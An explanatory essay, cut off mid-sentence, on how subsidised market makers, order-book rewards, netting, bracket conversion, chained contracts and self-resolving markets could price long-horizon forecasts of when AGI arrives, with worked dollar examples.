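*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) builds a market from a scoring rule, a formula that pays forecasters according to the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gave that outcome a probability of r receives b × ln r plus a constant, where b sets the size of the payments. Honest forecasts earn the most on average. In the market, anyone may replace the current forecast if they agree to pay the previous forecaster what the rule awards.

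Suppose b is $10,000. Someone who moves the forecast from 30% to 50% gains 10,000 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.3), or $5,108, if the event happens, and loses 10,000 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5), or $3,365, if it doesn't. If a second person then moves it to 80% and the event happens, that person gains $4,700. The sponsor owes the two of them $9,808, the same as it would owe one person for moving the forecast from 30% to 80%. This total depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many trades happen in between.

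Traders buy contracts and don't need to know about the scores. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, give the equivalent formula for the total that traders have paid:

C = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))

Here qᵢ is the number of contracts on outcome i that traders hold, and the sum runs over all outcomes. A buyer pays the amount by which the trade raises C. The price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of the same term for every outcome, so prices always add up to $1.

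A larger b makes the market deeper. With b at 10,000 and the price at 50 cents, a trader has to buy about 400 contracts to raise the price by one cent. Doubling b doubles both that number and the most the sponsor can lose.

The sponsor's maximum loss is b ln n for a question with n outcomes that start at equal prices. With b = $10,000, that is $6,931 for a yes-or-no question that opens at 50%. A sponsor who opens at 30% could lose up to $12,040 if YES wins and up to $3,567 if NO wins. If 30% is the right starting probability, the average loss can't exceed $6,109.

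Better formulas can reduce these costs only so far. Chen and Pennock proved that, among market makers that treat all outcomes alike and have the same maximum loss, none is deeper than another at every price. Keeping a depth of at least 400 contracts per one-cent price move at all prices means risking at least $5,000 on a yes-or-no question, compared with $6,931 under the logarithmic rule. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets*, by Nueve and Waggoner, proposes a design that has a lower worst-case loss than the common baseline and keeps most of the baseline's guarantees.

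### One trade with a five-year wait

Hanson says that a risk-neutral trader should expect to profit whenever their beliefs differ at all from the market's. This holds if the contract pays soon. If the payout is far off, discounting matters as much with a subsidised market maker as on any other exchange.

Suppose the market maker quotes 30% on AGI within five years, b is 10,000, and a trader puts the chance at 50%. Buying until the price reaches 50% takes 8,473 YES contracts and costs $3,365. The trader expects them to pay $4,236 on average, for a profit of $872. But discounted at 4% a year, $4,236 in five years is worth only $3,482 today, which cuts the expected profit to $117.

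The trader can do better by stopping sooner, when the price reaches 41.1 cents, because that is what a contract with a 50% chance of paying $1 in five years is worth today.

| | Stop at 41% | Continue to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| YES contracts bought | 4,873 | 8,473 |
| Cost | $1,726 | $3,365 |
| Average payout in five years | $2,437 | $4,236 |
| Value of that payout today | $2,003 | $3,482 |
| Expected profit today | $277 | $117 |

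If the sponsor multiplies b by ten, every dollar figure in the table rises tenfold, but the trader still stops at 41%. Someone who puts the chance at 35% still won't trade, because YES is worth 28.8 cents to them and costs 30 cents. A subsidy pays people to find and reveal information and lets them trade larger amounts, but it doesn't narrow the no-trade band.

Interest on the position would move the stopping price. If the exchange paid 4% on the position's market value and the price stayed at 50 cents, the interest on 8,473 contracts would be worth $754 today. That would restore the full profit of $872 and make it worthwhile to buy until the price reaches 50%.

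The market maker also lets traders leave early, since it always buys contracts back. A trader whose purchases raise the price from 30% to 50%, and who sells everything back before anyone else trades, gets back exactly the $3,365 they paid. An early sale is profitable only if later buyers have pushed the price up.

The wait also makes information more expensive for the sponsor. Suppose the trader's research costs $10,000. For the trader to recover that cost with no wait, the liquidity parameter b must be about 115,000, and the sponsor could lose up to $138,000. A five-year wait raises the required b to about 361,000 and more than triples the sponsor's possible loss, to $435,000.

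### Manifold's pool

Manifold uses a different formula for yes-or-no markets. According to *Market details*, a copy of its 2022 documentation, every trade keeps a weighted geometric mean of the shares in the market maker's pool constant. This mean is Yᵖ × N¹⁻ᵖ, where Y and N are the numbers of YES and NO shares and p is the starting probability the market's creator chose. The price of YES is pN ÷ (pN + (1 − p)Y).

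Manifold Markets described the same rule for a single bet in a 2022 draft. A bet of M100 becomes 100 YES and 100 NO shares. The NO shares go into the pool, and the trader receives as many YES shares as the pool can give up without changing the weighted mean.

The weights let a sponsor use the whole subsidy at any starting price. With the ordinary constant-product formula, which multiplies the two reserves without weights, a sponsor opening a market at 33% with $100 can use 100 YES shares but only 50 NO shares. The sponsor keeps the other 50 NO shares as an unwanted bet. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) explains how Manifold's version avoids this. If someone adds a subsidy later, Manifold adjusts p to fit the current price, but a user complains in *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025) that it discards the surplus in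 multiple-choice markets. Markets on when AGI will arrive can be multiple-choice, with a separate answer for each possible year.

Suppose a sponsor puts M1,000 into a pool at 30%. A trader can raise the price to 50% by betting M289, which leaves 553 YES shares and 1,289 NO shares in the pool. The table shows the pool's value at resolution for several final prices, and its average value if the final price is an accurate probability.

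| Final price | If YES wins | If NO wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | M4,340 | M533 | M723 |
| 30% | M1,000 | M1,000 | M1,000 |
| 50% | M553 | M1,289 | M921 |
| 95% | M70 | M3,119 | M223 |

The last column matches the documentation, in which Manifold tells people who subsidise a market to expect a loss and says they get back less the further the probability has moved. This is true only on average, because a pool can gain if traders push the price the wrong way.

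At this starting price, the two formulas cost the sponsor about the same. A Manifold pool would need about M11,600 for the earlier bet of 3,365 to move the price from 30% to 50%. The sponsor could lose nearly all of that, compared with at most 12,040 under the logarithmic rule.

### Paying people to post offers

Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later moved to an order book. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that an automated market maker is worth its cost when a market has few traders, but unnecessary once trading is busy. By that argument, a thinly traded contract on AGI in the 2030s is a good candidate for one, even on an exchange that uses order books for its busier markets.

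Polymarket instead subsidises some order books through liquidity rewards, which pay traders for keeping limit orders open near the market's midpoint price, whether or not anyone accepts them. Polymarket checks the book every minute and scores each order by its size and its distance from the midpoint. If orders must be within 3 cents of the midpoint to qualify, an order 1 cent away scores 44% as much per contract as one at the midpoint, and an order 2 cents away scores 11%. Orders on only one side of the book count for a third as much, or for nothing if the price is below 10 cents or above 90. Each day, traders share the market's reward in proportion to their scores.

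An order stops earning when its owner cancels it or someone accepts it. All payments stop when the market closes or Polymarket ends the reward, so traders who post orders on a ten-year contract cannot count on being paid for the full ten years.

The wait makes these offers expensive to post. Someone who puts the chance of AGI within five years at 50% and discounts at 4% a year would bid at most 41 cents for YES and ask at least 59. Both prices are 9 cents from the midpoint, too far away to earn anything under a 3-cent limit. Anyone who posts closer offers needs a reward large enough to cover the loss on contracts they get stuck with. That loss is small if buyers and sellers arrive in equal numbers, since the poster can cancel YES contracts against NO contracts and recover the cash, but large if everyone wants the same side.

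### Who would pay for a decade

A forecast of AGI's arrival is useful to many people who have no reason to pay for it, because anyone can read the market price for free. Hanson mentions this free-riding problem among potential sponsors. An exchange that relies on trading fees also has little reason to subsidise the market, since a market with little trading brings in few fees.

Manifold spreads the cost among its users by charging creators a fee to open a market and putting all of it into the pool. Under an older rule, described in Manifold Markets' *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?*, the company added M20 for each of a market's first 100 traders, up to a total of M2,000, so most of the money went to markets that were already popular.

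*Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes two forecasting markets funded by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. DAGGRE, which covered foreign events, ran from September 2011 to May 2013 with about 100 questions at a time and 300 users a month. It paid users $3,000 a month, apparently in total, regardless of how well they forecast. Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology, and its planners expected about 1,000 questions at a time and 3,000 unpaid users a month. SciCast's subject was close to AGI, but a ten-year market would have to run six times as long as DAGGRE, which lasted 20 months.

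Sponsors also lose interest on money set aside for a long-running market. A sponsor who opens at 30% with b set to 10,000 must set aside $12,040 to cover the worst-case loss. Over ten years at 4%, the lost interest comes to $5,782, nearly as much as the largest average loss of $6,109. Keeping the idle pool in Treasury bills would therefore save almost half the total cost. Kalshi pays interest on both cash and positions, so an eligible sponsor could recover most of the lost interest there.

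A sponsor can't safely deposit less at the start and rely on interest to make up the difference. Although $8,134 grows to $12,040 in ten years, a contract on AGI before a deadline can pay YES at any time, and YES is the outcome that costs this sponsor most. If AGI arrived in the second year, the pool would be far short. Hanson's alternative avoids this problem by having the contracts pay in index-fund shares, like the share-backed stakes described earlier, so the sponsor can deposit the full number at the start.

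### When to release the subsidy

A pool that nobody adjusts may lose most of its money late in the market. Paradigm's *pm-AMM* models this for events decided by something like the score of a game, where news arrives steadily and matters most near the end. The paper describes a pool that loses the same share of its value at every price. In a ten-year market, such a pool would on average still have 71% of its original value after five years, but would lose the last 32% in the final year.

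*Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026) shows how a sponsor can change when losses occur by withdrawing money on a schedule. Suppose a sponsor has $20,000 and is willing to lose $5,000 on average over ten years. To spread that loss evenly at $500 a year, the sponsor puts $10,000 into the pool and gradually reduces its depth, to 71% of the starting level after five years and 50% after seven and a half. To get more information early, the sponsor can instead put in all $20,000 and withdraw it faster. Two-thirds of the expected loss then comes in the first five years.

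These schedules suit an election better than the arrival of AGI. Paradigm warns that its model doesn't fit one-time surprises, such as whether an earthquake will happen by a certain date. An AGI contract is much like this, because a single announcement could settle it on any day. There is little reason to expect most of the news in the contract's final year, so a sponsor who withdrew money as the deadline approached might leave the market with little liquidity when the news came.

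Adding money in yearly instalments is a simpler alternative. Each instalment starts from the current price, so none of it pays for earlier price changes. But with only a tenth of the subsidy in place in the first year, the trader who moves the price from 30% to 41% earns about $28 instead of $277, which is hardly enough to reward any research. Instalments would save money by paying for less information in the early years, when a warning might be most useful.

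Manifold also releases subsidies gradually, but for a different reason. Manifold Markets' *What is the liquidity pool?* explains that some users would subsidise a market, place a bet, and then withdraw the subsidy to make their profits look better. Manifold therefore banned withdrawals and began adding new subsidies slowly, at random times. The ban also prevents sponsors from reducing a pool's depth as a deadline approaches.

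### Losses when news arrives

An automated market maker changes its price only when someone trades. If a leading company announces AGI while the market maker still quotes 30%, the first trader to respond can buy at prices that everyone knows are too low. Suppose the true probability is 95% after the announcement. With b at 10,000, the trader can push the price to 95% by buying 37,917 contracts for $26,391, for an expected profit of about $9,630.

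That is 11 times what the trader in the earlier example would earn with no wait, and 35 times the $277 left after discounting. The announcement may also settle the contract within days, so the fast trader gives up almost no interest. In a market on a distant event, much of the subsidy could therefore go to people who read the news quickly instead of people who forecast the event. The sponsor gets little for that money, since the announcement was public anyway.

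*Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that people who post limit orders can revise or cancel them as information arrives, which an automated maker with a fixed pricing rule can't do. This ability protects them and keeps Polymarket's rewards from going to whoever reacts to news fastest, but the depth the rewards paid for may disappear when people most want to trade. A sponsor could halt an automated maker after major news, but someone would have to notice the news before the traders did.

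### Evidence on accuracy

The evidence that subsidised market makers improve forecasts is limited. Hanson cites experiments in which human market makers combined people's information as well as ordinary trading did. He also cites the Hollywood Stock Exchange, which used automated market makers for thousands of films. Play-money markets predicted the 2000 Oscar winners better than four out of five newspaper columnists, but there was no unsubsidised version to compare them with.

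Markets can also be accurate without an automated maker if enough people trade. In the Iowa Electronic Markets, traders deal directly with one another, and prices were closer than major opinion polls to the results of US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons. However, the case for a subsidy rests on questions that, unlike elections, don't attract many traders.

In *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets*, Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida (2009) tested the mechanism in the laboratory with very few traders. They compared a market maker with simple markets, with a market that fills all its orders at once, and with people who made forecasts on their own. One set of trials had three people and three related yes-or-no questions. This is close to the thin market Hanson had in mind, but the experiment did not compare sizes of subsidy, and nobody had to wait years for a payout.

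Manifold could test this more directly by opening copies of the same AGI question with pools of different sizes. If the arithmetic above is right, the larger pools would attract more research and trading, but traders with the same beliefs and the same other uses for their mana would stop trading at the same prices in every copy.

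## Linked contracts on arrival dates

An exchange that lists a separate AGI contract for every year divides its traders and their money among many markets. Logical links between the contracts can let traders do more with the same money. If AGI arrives before 2028, it has also arrived before 2030, and it can arrive for the first time in only one year. Some combinations of contracts are therefore certain to pay at least a known sum, and the exchange can return that sum to the holder early, which is called netting.

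### Deadlines

Suppose that at the start of 2027 an exchange offers contracts on five deadlines. It could express the same forecast with six contracts on arrival-time brackets, exactly one of which will pay out.

| Bracket | Price of YES | Deadline | Price of YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20 cents | Before 2028 | 20 cents |
| 2028 | 15 cents | Before 2029 | 35 cents |
| 2029 | 10 cents | Before 2030 | 45 cents |
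| 2030 | 10 cents | Before 2031 | 55 cents |
| 2031 | 5 cents | Before 2032 | 60 cents |
| 2032 or later, or never | 40 cents | | |

YES on "before 2030" pays if AGI arrives in 2027, 2028 or 2029, while YES on "before 2028" pays only if it arrives in 2027. The 25-cent difference between their prices is the price of arrival in 2028 or 2029. Dividing it by the 80% chance that 2027 passes without AGI gives a 31% chance that AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029 if it does not arrive in 2027.

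Subtracting one price from another also combines their errors. At 4% interest, people have no reason to trade at 20 cents if they put the chance of AGI before 2028 between 17% and 21%, or at 45 cents if they put the chance of AGI before 2030 between 38% and 51%. Someone whose estimates fall in both ranges could therefore put the chance of arrival in 2028 or 2029 anywhere from 17% to 34% and have no reason to correct either price.

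A contract with a later deadline should never be cheaper than one with an earlier deadline, because it pays whenever the earlier one does. If "before 2030" fell to 18 cents while "before 2028" stayed at 20, a trader could buy YES on 2030 for 18 cents and NO on 2028 for 80 cents. The pair would cost 98 cents and pay at least $1.

| AGI arrives | YES on "before 2030" | NO on "before 2028" | Total |
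|---|---|---|---|
| In 2027 | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| In 2028 or 2029 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| In 2030 or later, or never | $0 | $1 | $1 |

One of the two contracts must win by January 2028, so the pair pays at least a dollar by then. However, a certain gain of 2 cents on 98 is only about 2% for a year's wait, less than a deposit pays. The chance of a second dollar makes this pair attractive, but adds little when the deadlines are far away and only a year apart. On one Manifold ladder, "before 2038" was priced one percentage point above "before 2039".

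With netting, the exchange returns the certain dollar immediately. At the prices in the first table, the pair costs $1.25, so the trader would have only 25 cents locked up, which is the price the subtraction gave. The remaining bet would pay $1 if AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029.

Kalshi already requires less collateral for some linked contracts. In an example from its *Collateral Return*, a trader buys YES on more than 1 million airport security checks in a day for 80 cents and NO on more than 3 million for 70 cents. At least one of these must pay $1, so Kalshi takes 50 cents instead of $1.50. Traders have to switch the feature on, and Kalshi decides which groups of contracts qualify. Its examples don't include AGI deadlines, but the logic is the same.

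Polymarket's *Combinatorial Positions* describes another way to build such a bet, using a single contract that pays only if all its parts win. YES on "before 2030" combined with NO on "before 2028" would pay $1 for arrival in 2028 or 2029 and nothing otherwise, if Polymarket allowed both parts to come from the same ladder.

### Year brackets and conversion

Brackets allow more netting than deadlines because only one of them can win. Suppose a trader holds NO on m of the brackets. If the winning bracket is one of those m, one NO loses and the other m − 1 pay. If the winner is a different bracket, all m pay. The trader therefore always receives m − 1 dollars, plus one more if the winner is outside the group. One YES on each bracket outside the group would pay exactly that extra dollar, so

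NO on m brackets = (m − 1) dollars + YES on each of the other brackets.

Buying NO on all five years in the table costs $4.40. By the identity, this position is worth $4 in cash plus a YES on "2032 or later, or never", which costs 40 cents. A doubter who converts the five contracts gets $4 back and keeps the same bet.

Conversion also changes prices. Suppose instead that traders are almost certain AGI won't arrive before 2032, and that the exchange will settle all six contracts at the end of 2031. With five years to wait and 4% interest, D is 0.82, so without conversion a NO on any of the first five brackets is worth 82 cents, 18 cents less than it will almost certainly pay. All five would cost $4.10. A trader could convert them into $4 and a YES on the last bracket worth 82 cents, for a total of $4.82. Traders would therefore buy NO contracts until the five together cost about $4.82, or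 96.4 cents each. This cuts the discount on each NO to a fifth, from 18 cents to 3.6.

If the exchange paid out on each NO contract as its year passed, NO contracts for nearer years would start with smaller discounts. The average discount would be about 11 cents without conversion, and conversion would still reduce it to 3.6 cents. Gebele and Matthes derived the general formula, (1 − D) ÷ (n − 1) for n brackets, and found that real prices followed the predicted order.

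Conversion makes the price of each year more accurate, but it doesn't remove the discount altogether. When each NO costs 96.4 cents, YES on each of the five years costs 3.6 cents, and the last bracket costs 82 cents. The five years then add up to an 18% chance of AGI before 2032, though traders think it almost impossible. A single contract on that deadline could be wrong by the same amount, so brackets with conversion don't make the total more accurate.

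### How exchanges return the money

Polymarket calls its system negative risk. Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets* gives an example in which the possible winners of the 2024 presidential election are Trump, Harris and "Other". A trader can convert one NO on "Other" into a YES on Trump and a YES on Harris. This releases no cash because the trader converts only one NO contract (m = 1). ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* confirms that a trader who converts several NO contracts at once also receives collateral.

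To convert the doubter's five NO contracts, the program on the blockchain creates a YES and a NO on the last bracket. It now has a NO on every bracket, a set that is certain to pay $5. It takes all six NO contracts out of circulation and gives the trader the new YES and $4. The fifth dollar backs the new YES. These steps form a single transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do.

Kalshi returns collateral without exchanging the contracts. One of its examples of a suitable group is contracts on the month a bill becomes law, which are very similar to contracts on the year AGI arrives. A trader who bought NO on 2027 for 80 cents and NO on 2028 for 85 cents would pay 65 cents instead of $1.65. The contracts don't have to cover every possibility, as long as no more than one can win.

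This makes it harder to leave early, which matters more when a market lasts for years. If NO on 2028 rises to 90 cents and the trader sells it, Kalshi takes back the dollar it released, so the trader has to add 10 cents to complete the sale. Polymarket's American exchange also takes back released money when a trader closes one of the positions, and it rejects the order if the trader has already used that money elsewhere. A trader who has put the released money into other bets may therefore be unable to react to news about AGI.

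In *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it*, EvanDaniel proposed that Manifold lend traders upfront the amount a multiple-choice position is certain to return. A trader who buys 100 NO shares on each of the five years for M440 is certain to get back at least M400. Manifold's free loans would take months to return that much and might reach the per-market cap first. Under the proposal, the trader would receive the M400 immediately, and it would not count towards the cap. This loan would be safer than an ordinary position loan because the position would repay it whichever bracket won, provided Manifold collected the debt when the trader sold any part of the position.

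### Fees, order books and one-way conversion

Because of fees, conversion can correct only errors above a certain size. A 1% fee on everything a trader receives from a conversion would raise the discount in the six-bracket example from 3.6 to 4.6 cents. Trading fees are extra. Under Gebele and Matthes's formula for Polymarket, anyone who accepts a standing offer at price p pays a coefficient times p(1 − p). Since November 20, 2026, Polymarket has set the coefficient at 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the subject, and charged nothing on geopolitics. Buying all five NO contracts at the prices in the first table would cost 2.6 cents in fees at a coefficient of 0.05 and 0.5 cents at 0.01.

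Separate order books are a bigger obstacle for a thinly traded AGI question. To profit from a conversion, a trader has to buy NO contracts in five books and sell a YES contract in the sixth. If each book has a 3-cent spread, the trader loses 1.5 cents on each of the six trades, so the YES midpoints can add up to as much as $1.09 before conversion is worthwhile. The book with the fewest offers also limits how many sets the trader can convert. A logarithmic market maker that covers all six brackets avoids this, because its prices always add up to $1.

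Conversion on Polymarket has also worked in only one direction, so a trader who bought YES on all six brackets for a total of 96 cents would be certain of $1 but would have to wait for it. Over five years, the gain is about 0.8% a year. If the trader could earn 4% interest elsewhere, the set would have to fall to 82 cents before it was worth buying, so bracket prices could add up to well under 100% for years.

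In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) looked for both kinds of error in sampled hours of Polymarket trading between April 14 and May 19, 2026. They found 2,098 episodes in which YES contracts were too cheap compared with equivalent NO contracts, and only 36 in which NO contracts were too cheap. In Polymarket's earlier markets, which used an automated market maker and had no conversion, the two errors were about equally common. The periods and trading systems differ too much to prove that conversion caused the change, but most of the remaining errors are ones that conversion could not correct.

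In a longer set of transactions, Gebele and colleagues estimated that traders made $1.086 million from conversions and only about $32,000 by assembling complete sets to hold until settlement. The ten most successful accounts made about three-quarters of the conversion profits. The median profit on a conversion had fallen to about 8 cents by early 2026, and AGI brackets might not attract enough trading to make such small profits worth pursuing.

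Gebele and colleagues also built a prototype that converts YES contracts back into cash or NO contracts. The prototype needs a final list of outcomes. Polymarket reserves empty places in some markets for candidates who may enter later. An empty place can't win, so a NO contract on it is as good as cash, and a program that handed out such contracts would be giving money away. Year brackets have an obvious final list, so AGI markets should suit two-way conversion better than elections do. Two-way conversion may have already begun, since Dune, a blockchain data company, lists "horizontal" splits and merges among the operations on Polymarket's newer system.

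### The last bracket

The last bracket has to cover everything the others leave out, including the possibility that AGI never arrives. If it covered only 2032 to 2040 and AGI arrived in 2045, no bracket would win. The NO contracts on the five earlier years would then pay $5, but a trader who had converted those contracts would have only $4 and a worthless YES. Kalshi's method would still be safe, because it returns only the smallest amount the contracts could pay.

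The last bracket, "2032 or later, or never", is so broad that a price of 40 cents could mean traders expect AGI in 2033 or think it is impossible. Adding a bracket for every year to 2049 would separate these views, but the last contracts would take 23 years to settle. At 4% interest, a guaranteed dollar paid in 23 years is worth only 41 cents today.

An exchange could start with few brackets and split the last one later, but that would change what holders of that bracket own. Polymarket has this problem with "Other", which covers fewer candidates whenever a new one gets a separate contract, and Polymarket advises people not to trade it.

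The last bracket can also make an average date almost meaningless. At the same prices, the mean arrival year in the first table is 2030 if a website counts the last bracket as 2032, and 2037 if it counts the bracket as 2050. "Never" can't be assigned a year at all. The median is 2030 in every case, because the prices for 2027 to 2030 add up to 55 cents. The median is the better summary unless the last bracket costs more than 50 cents. In that case, it shows only that AGI probably won't arrive in any of the listed years.

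### Contracts that don't quite match

Netting is safe only if the linked contracts use the same definition of AGI. Suppose "before 2028" requires a company to announce AGI and "before 2030" requires a system to pass a Turing test. If a company announced AGI in 2027 but no system passed the test until 2031, NO on the first contract and YES on the second would both lose. An exchange that had already returned the dollar that this pair was supposed to guarantee would be short of money.

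Contracts with identical wording can still resolve inconsistently if different people resolve them, or if the rules change in one market first. Manifold has a separate market for each AGI deadline, but the debate over replacing their criteria took place in the comments on the 2026 market. One user objected that "traders in the 2031 version should have the same rights", and noticed that people were already trading on the criteria that might replace the old ones. Others wanted to cancel the markets. Refunding only one of them would also break the guarantee, since someone who had paid 80 cents for NO on 2028 would get back 80 cents instead of $1. Applying one set of rules and one decision on the arrival date to every market would prevent this.

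### Races between events

A race contract resolves according to which of two events happens first. Manifold has had markets on whether AGI will arrive before a human walks on Mars, before there are working fusion reactors, and before Vladimir Putin stops being Russia's leader. A race needs no deadline, so its result doesn't depend on whether AGI arrives before an arbitrary date such as the end of 2029. A race can also be more useful than a date forecast to someone whose plans depend on the order of events.

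The price of a contract on which of two events happens first is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. Suppose AGI has a steady 10% chance of arriving each year and a human Mars landing has a 5% chance. AGI comes first about two-thirds of the time, so YES on "AGI before a human walks on Mars" should cost about 67 cents. If both chances halve, the price stays at about 67 cents, although both events are now much further away. Estimating AGI's arrival date from the price requires a separate forecast for the Mars landing.

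The trader still has to wait for one of the events. In the first case, the race lasts nearly seven years on average, and at 4% interest the no-trade band is about 21 cents wide. In the second, it lasts more than 13 years and the band is about 34 cents wide. Both bands are wider than the one for a five-year deadline, and the race might never end. An exchange could promise to refund everyone if neither event had happened by 2035, but that would reintroduce a deadline, and traders who got refunds would have had their money tied up until then with no return.

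Races are also harder to net than deadlines. YES on "AGI before Mars" and NO on "AGI before the next Moon landing" don't fully hedge each other, because both lose if people land on Mars first, AGI comes second and the Moon landing third. A single market on which of the three will happen first would solve this, since only one answer could win. It would also settle as soon as any of the three happened, but a Moon landing next year would end it without revealing much about AGI.

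## Contracts settled on later forecasts or nearer events

Netting releases the part of a stake that a trader is certain to get back, but the rest stays locked up until AGI arrives or the deadline passes. A later-forecast contract releases the whole stake sooner, because it pays according to a market price or forecast recorded on a set date, perhaps a year from now, whether or not anyone has built AGI by then. A proxy contract also settles early, on a nearer event that traders take as evidence about AGI.

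### Paying next year's price

Suppose a YES share pays a dollar if AGI arrives within five years, and an exchange lists a second contract that settles at the price of that share a year from today. If the share then costs 45 cents, the second contract pays 45 cents to YES holders and 55 cents to NO holders. If AGI arrives during the year, YES holders receive the full dollar.

If next year's price is unbiased, a forecast of that price is also a forecast of AGI. For example, a trader might put the chance of AGI at 30% and the chance of a breakthrough this year at 25%. If the right price would be 60 cents after a breakthrough and 20 cents without one, the average is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20, or 30 cents. This must match the trader's 30% estimate, because anyone who expects next year's evidence to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

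This holds for probabilities but not for median dates, which is how Metaculus reports some of its AGI forecasts. Suppose there is a 60% chance that next year's evidence will point to 2030 and a 40% chance that it will point to 2050. Today's median is 2030, but next year's median will be 2038 on average. A contract tied to a Metaculus forecast should therefore pay out in proportion to the forecast probability of AGI before a fixed date.

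A yes-or-no threshold also loses information. *Iterative Prediction Markets* proposes a series of yearly markets in which traders bet on whether the next market will lean towards YES or NO. A commenter gave the example of whether a die rolled in 2030 will show a six. Every earlier market would lean NO and trade near 0%, although the true chance is one in six.

### A chain of five contracts

A contract that pays next year's price of an ordinary five-year AGI contract will reflect the errors in that price, because the ordinary contract will still have four years to run. A chain avoids this by making every contract last one year. The first pays the price of the second, the second pays the price of the third, and so on until the fifth, which pays if AGI has arrived.

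A commenter on *Higher order forecasts* suggested such a chain for questions about 2050. Someone replied that ordinary markets should already work this way, because a trader who expects the price to rise can buy now and sell later. But whoever buys an ordinary contract from that trader has to wait out the remaining years, while everyone in a chain gets paid after one year.

At 4% interest, a one-year wait leaves a no-trade band 3.8 cents wide, compared with 17.8 cents for a five-year wait. With the one-year wait, a trader who expects the second contract to cost 30 cents will buy YES on the first if it costs less than 28.8 cents, and NO if YES costs more than 32.7 cents.

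However, traders may expect the next contract to be mispriced. Even if everyone puts the chance of AGI at 30%, the fifth contract can trade at 32.7 cents before anyone has a reason to correct it. Traders who foresee this will value the fourth contract's payout at 32.7 cents instead of 30, so its price can reach 35.3 cents before they correct it, and the error grows with each earlier contract.

| Contract | Highest uncorrected price if traders expect the next one to cost 30 cents | Highest uncorrected price if they expect the next one to be at its own maximum |
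|---|---|---|
| Fifth (pays on AGI itself) | 32.7 cents | 32.7 cents |
| Fourth | 32.7 cents | 35.3 cents |
| Third | 32.7 cents | 37.8 cents |
| Second | 32.7 cents | 40.2 cents |
| First | 32.7 cents | 42.5 cents |

A single five-year contract has the same upper limit of 42.5 cents, so in the worst case the chain corrects nothing. A commenter on *Iterative Prediction Markets* made a similar point, expecting NO on a faster-than-light travel contract to trade at 90% one year, 91% the next and 92% the year after. The chain helps only if traders trust later traders to do better. But it also makes interest easier to arrange, because an exchange has to guarantee its rate for one year instead of five.

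Other biases can also accumulate. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* analyses the same kind of chain for AI forecasters that care only about rewards they receive soon after answering. A bias that applies at every step grows with the chain's length, whereas the last forecaster's ignorance about the event counts only once. The scoring rule determines how fast the bias grows. Under a squared-error rule, a bias of 2 points per step becomes 10 points after five steps. Under a logarithmic rule, the bias multiplies the odds by roughly the same factor at each step, so raising the odds by 10% per step turns a 30% forecast into 41% after five steps.

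Redwood Research expects training to correct such biases, because a forecaster loses reward whenever the next forecast differs from its own. In a market, traders who add a bias of their own lose money in the same way. But traders who correctly anticipate a bias in the next contract lose nothing, and only the last contract in the chain settles on AGI itself.

Any distortion in the last contract's price from the changing value of money also affects the earlier contracts. If that distortion lowers the last contract's price from 40 to 25 cents, traders in the earlier contracts will forecast 25 cents. A contract that pays out according to a Metaculus probability avoids most of this distortion, because Metaculus forecasters stake no money and the contract will usually pay out before AGI arrives.

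### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Some designs pay forecasters without checking the actual outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which people forecast one at a time, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns money for moving the forecast towards the final one and loses money for moving it away.

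The payments follow the logarithmic rule, so people can also trade contracts that pay one cent for each percentage point of the final forecast. In the earlier market-maker example, a trader paid $3,365 for 8,473 contracts to move the forecast from 30% to 50%. If the final forecast is 60%, the contracts pay 60 cents each, and the trader makes a profit of $1,719. If the forecast returns to 30%, the trader loses $823.

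The final forecast can stand in for the truth because the person who makes it has seen all the others. A trader might try to mislead that person with a false report, but the report affects the final forecast less as more people add information. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many later forecasters are enough. If everyone has a private clue that points the right way 70% of the time, 45 later forecasters guarantee that a trader will expect the final forecast to be within one percentage point of their own honest estimate. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, which seems more realistic for AGI, 149 are needed.

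Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium: nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium, but it pays nothing because nobody improves on the previous forecast. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, are indifferent to risk, forecast only once and would all agree if they had the same information. It also assumes that their clues are independent once the outcome is fixed. AGI forecasters read much of the same news and often disagree about what it means, so they violate at least two of these assumptions.

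*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises the possibility that traders will split into two camps, each dismissing the other as foolish and pushing the price back towards its own view. The result would depend heavily on which camp the last trader belonged to. The paper also questions the assumption that traders don't care about the outcome. A related design in *Evidence Markets* (2026) settles contracts using evidence that traders submit, which gives them a reason to withhold any that would hurt their positions.

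The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes two experiments with simpler markets that settled on their own prices. In a 2020 experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij, participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and these markets were as accurate as ordinary ones. However, so many participants failed a comprehension check that they may not have understood how the two kinds of market differed. In a 2012 experiment by Slamka and colleagues with 78 people, three versions of the self-settled market did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and none beat chance on yes-or-no questions.

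The review calls such a market a bubble with no fundamental value, in which people have little reason to be truthful beyond a general preference for honesty. It also describes a real market on whether psychology findings would replicate. The replications took too long, so the organisers settled the market on its final prices, which later proved right for 75% of the findings. None of the participating psychologists objected. But they had traded expecting the market to settle on the repl
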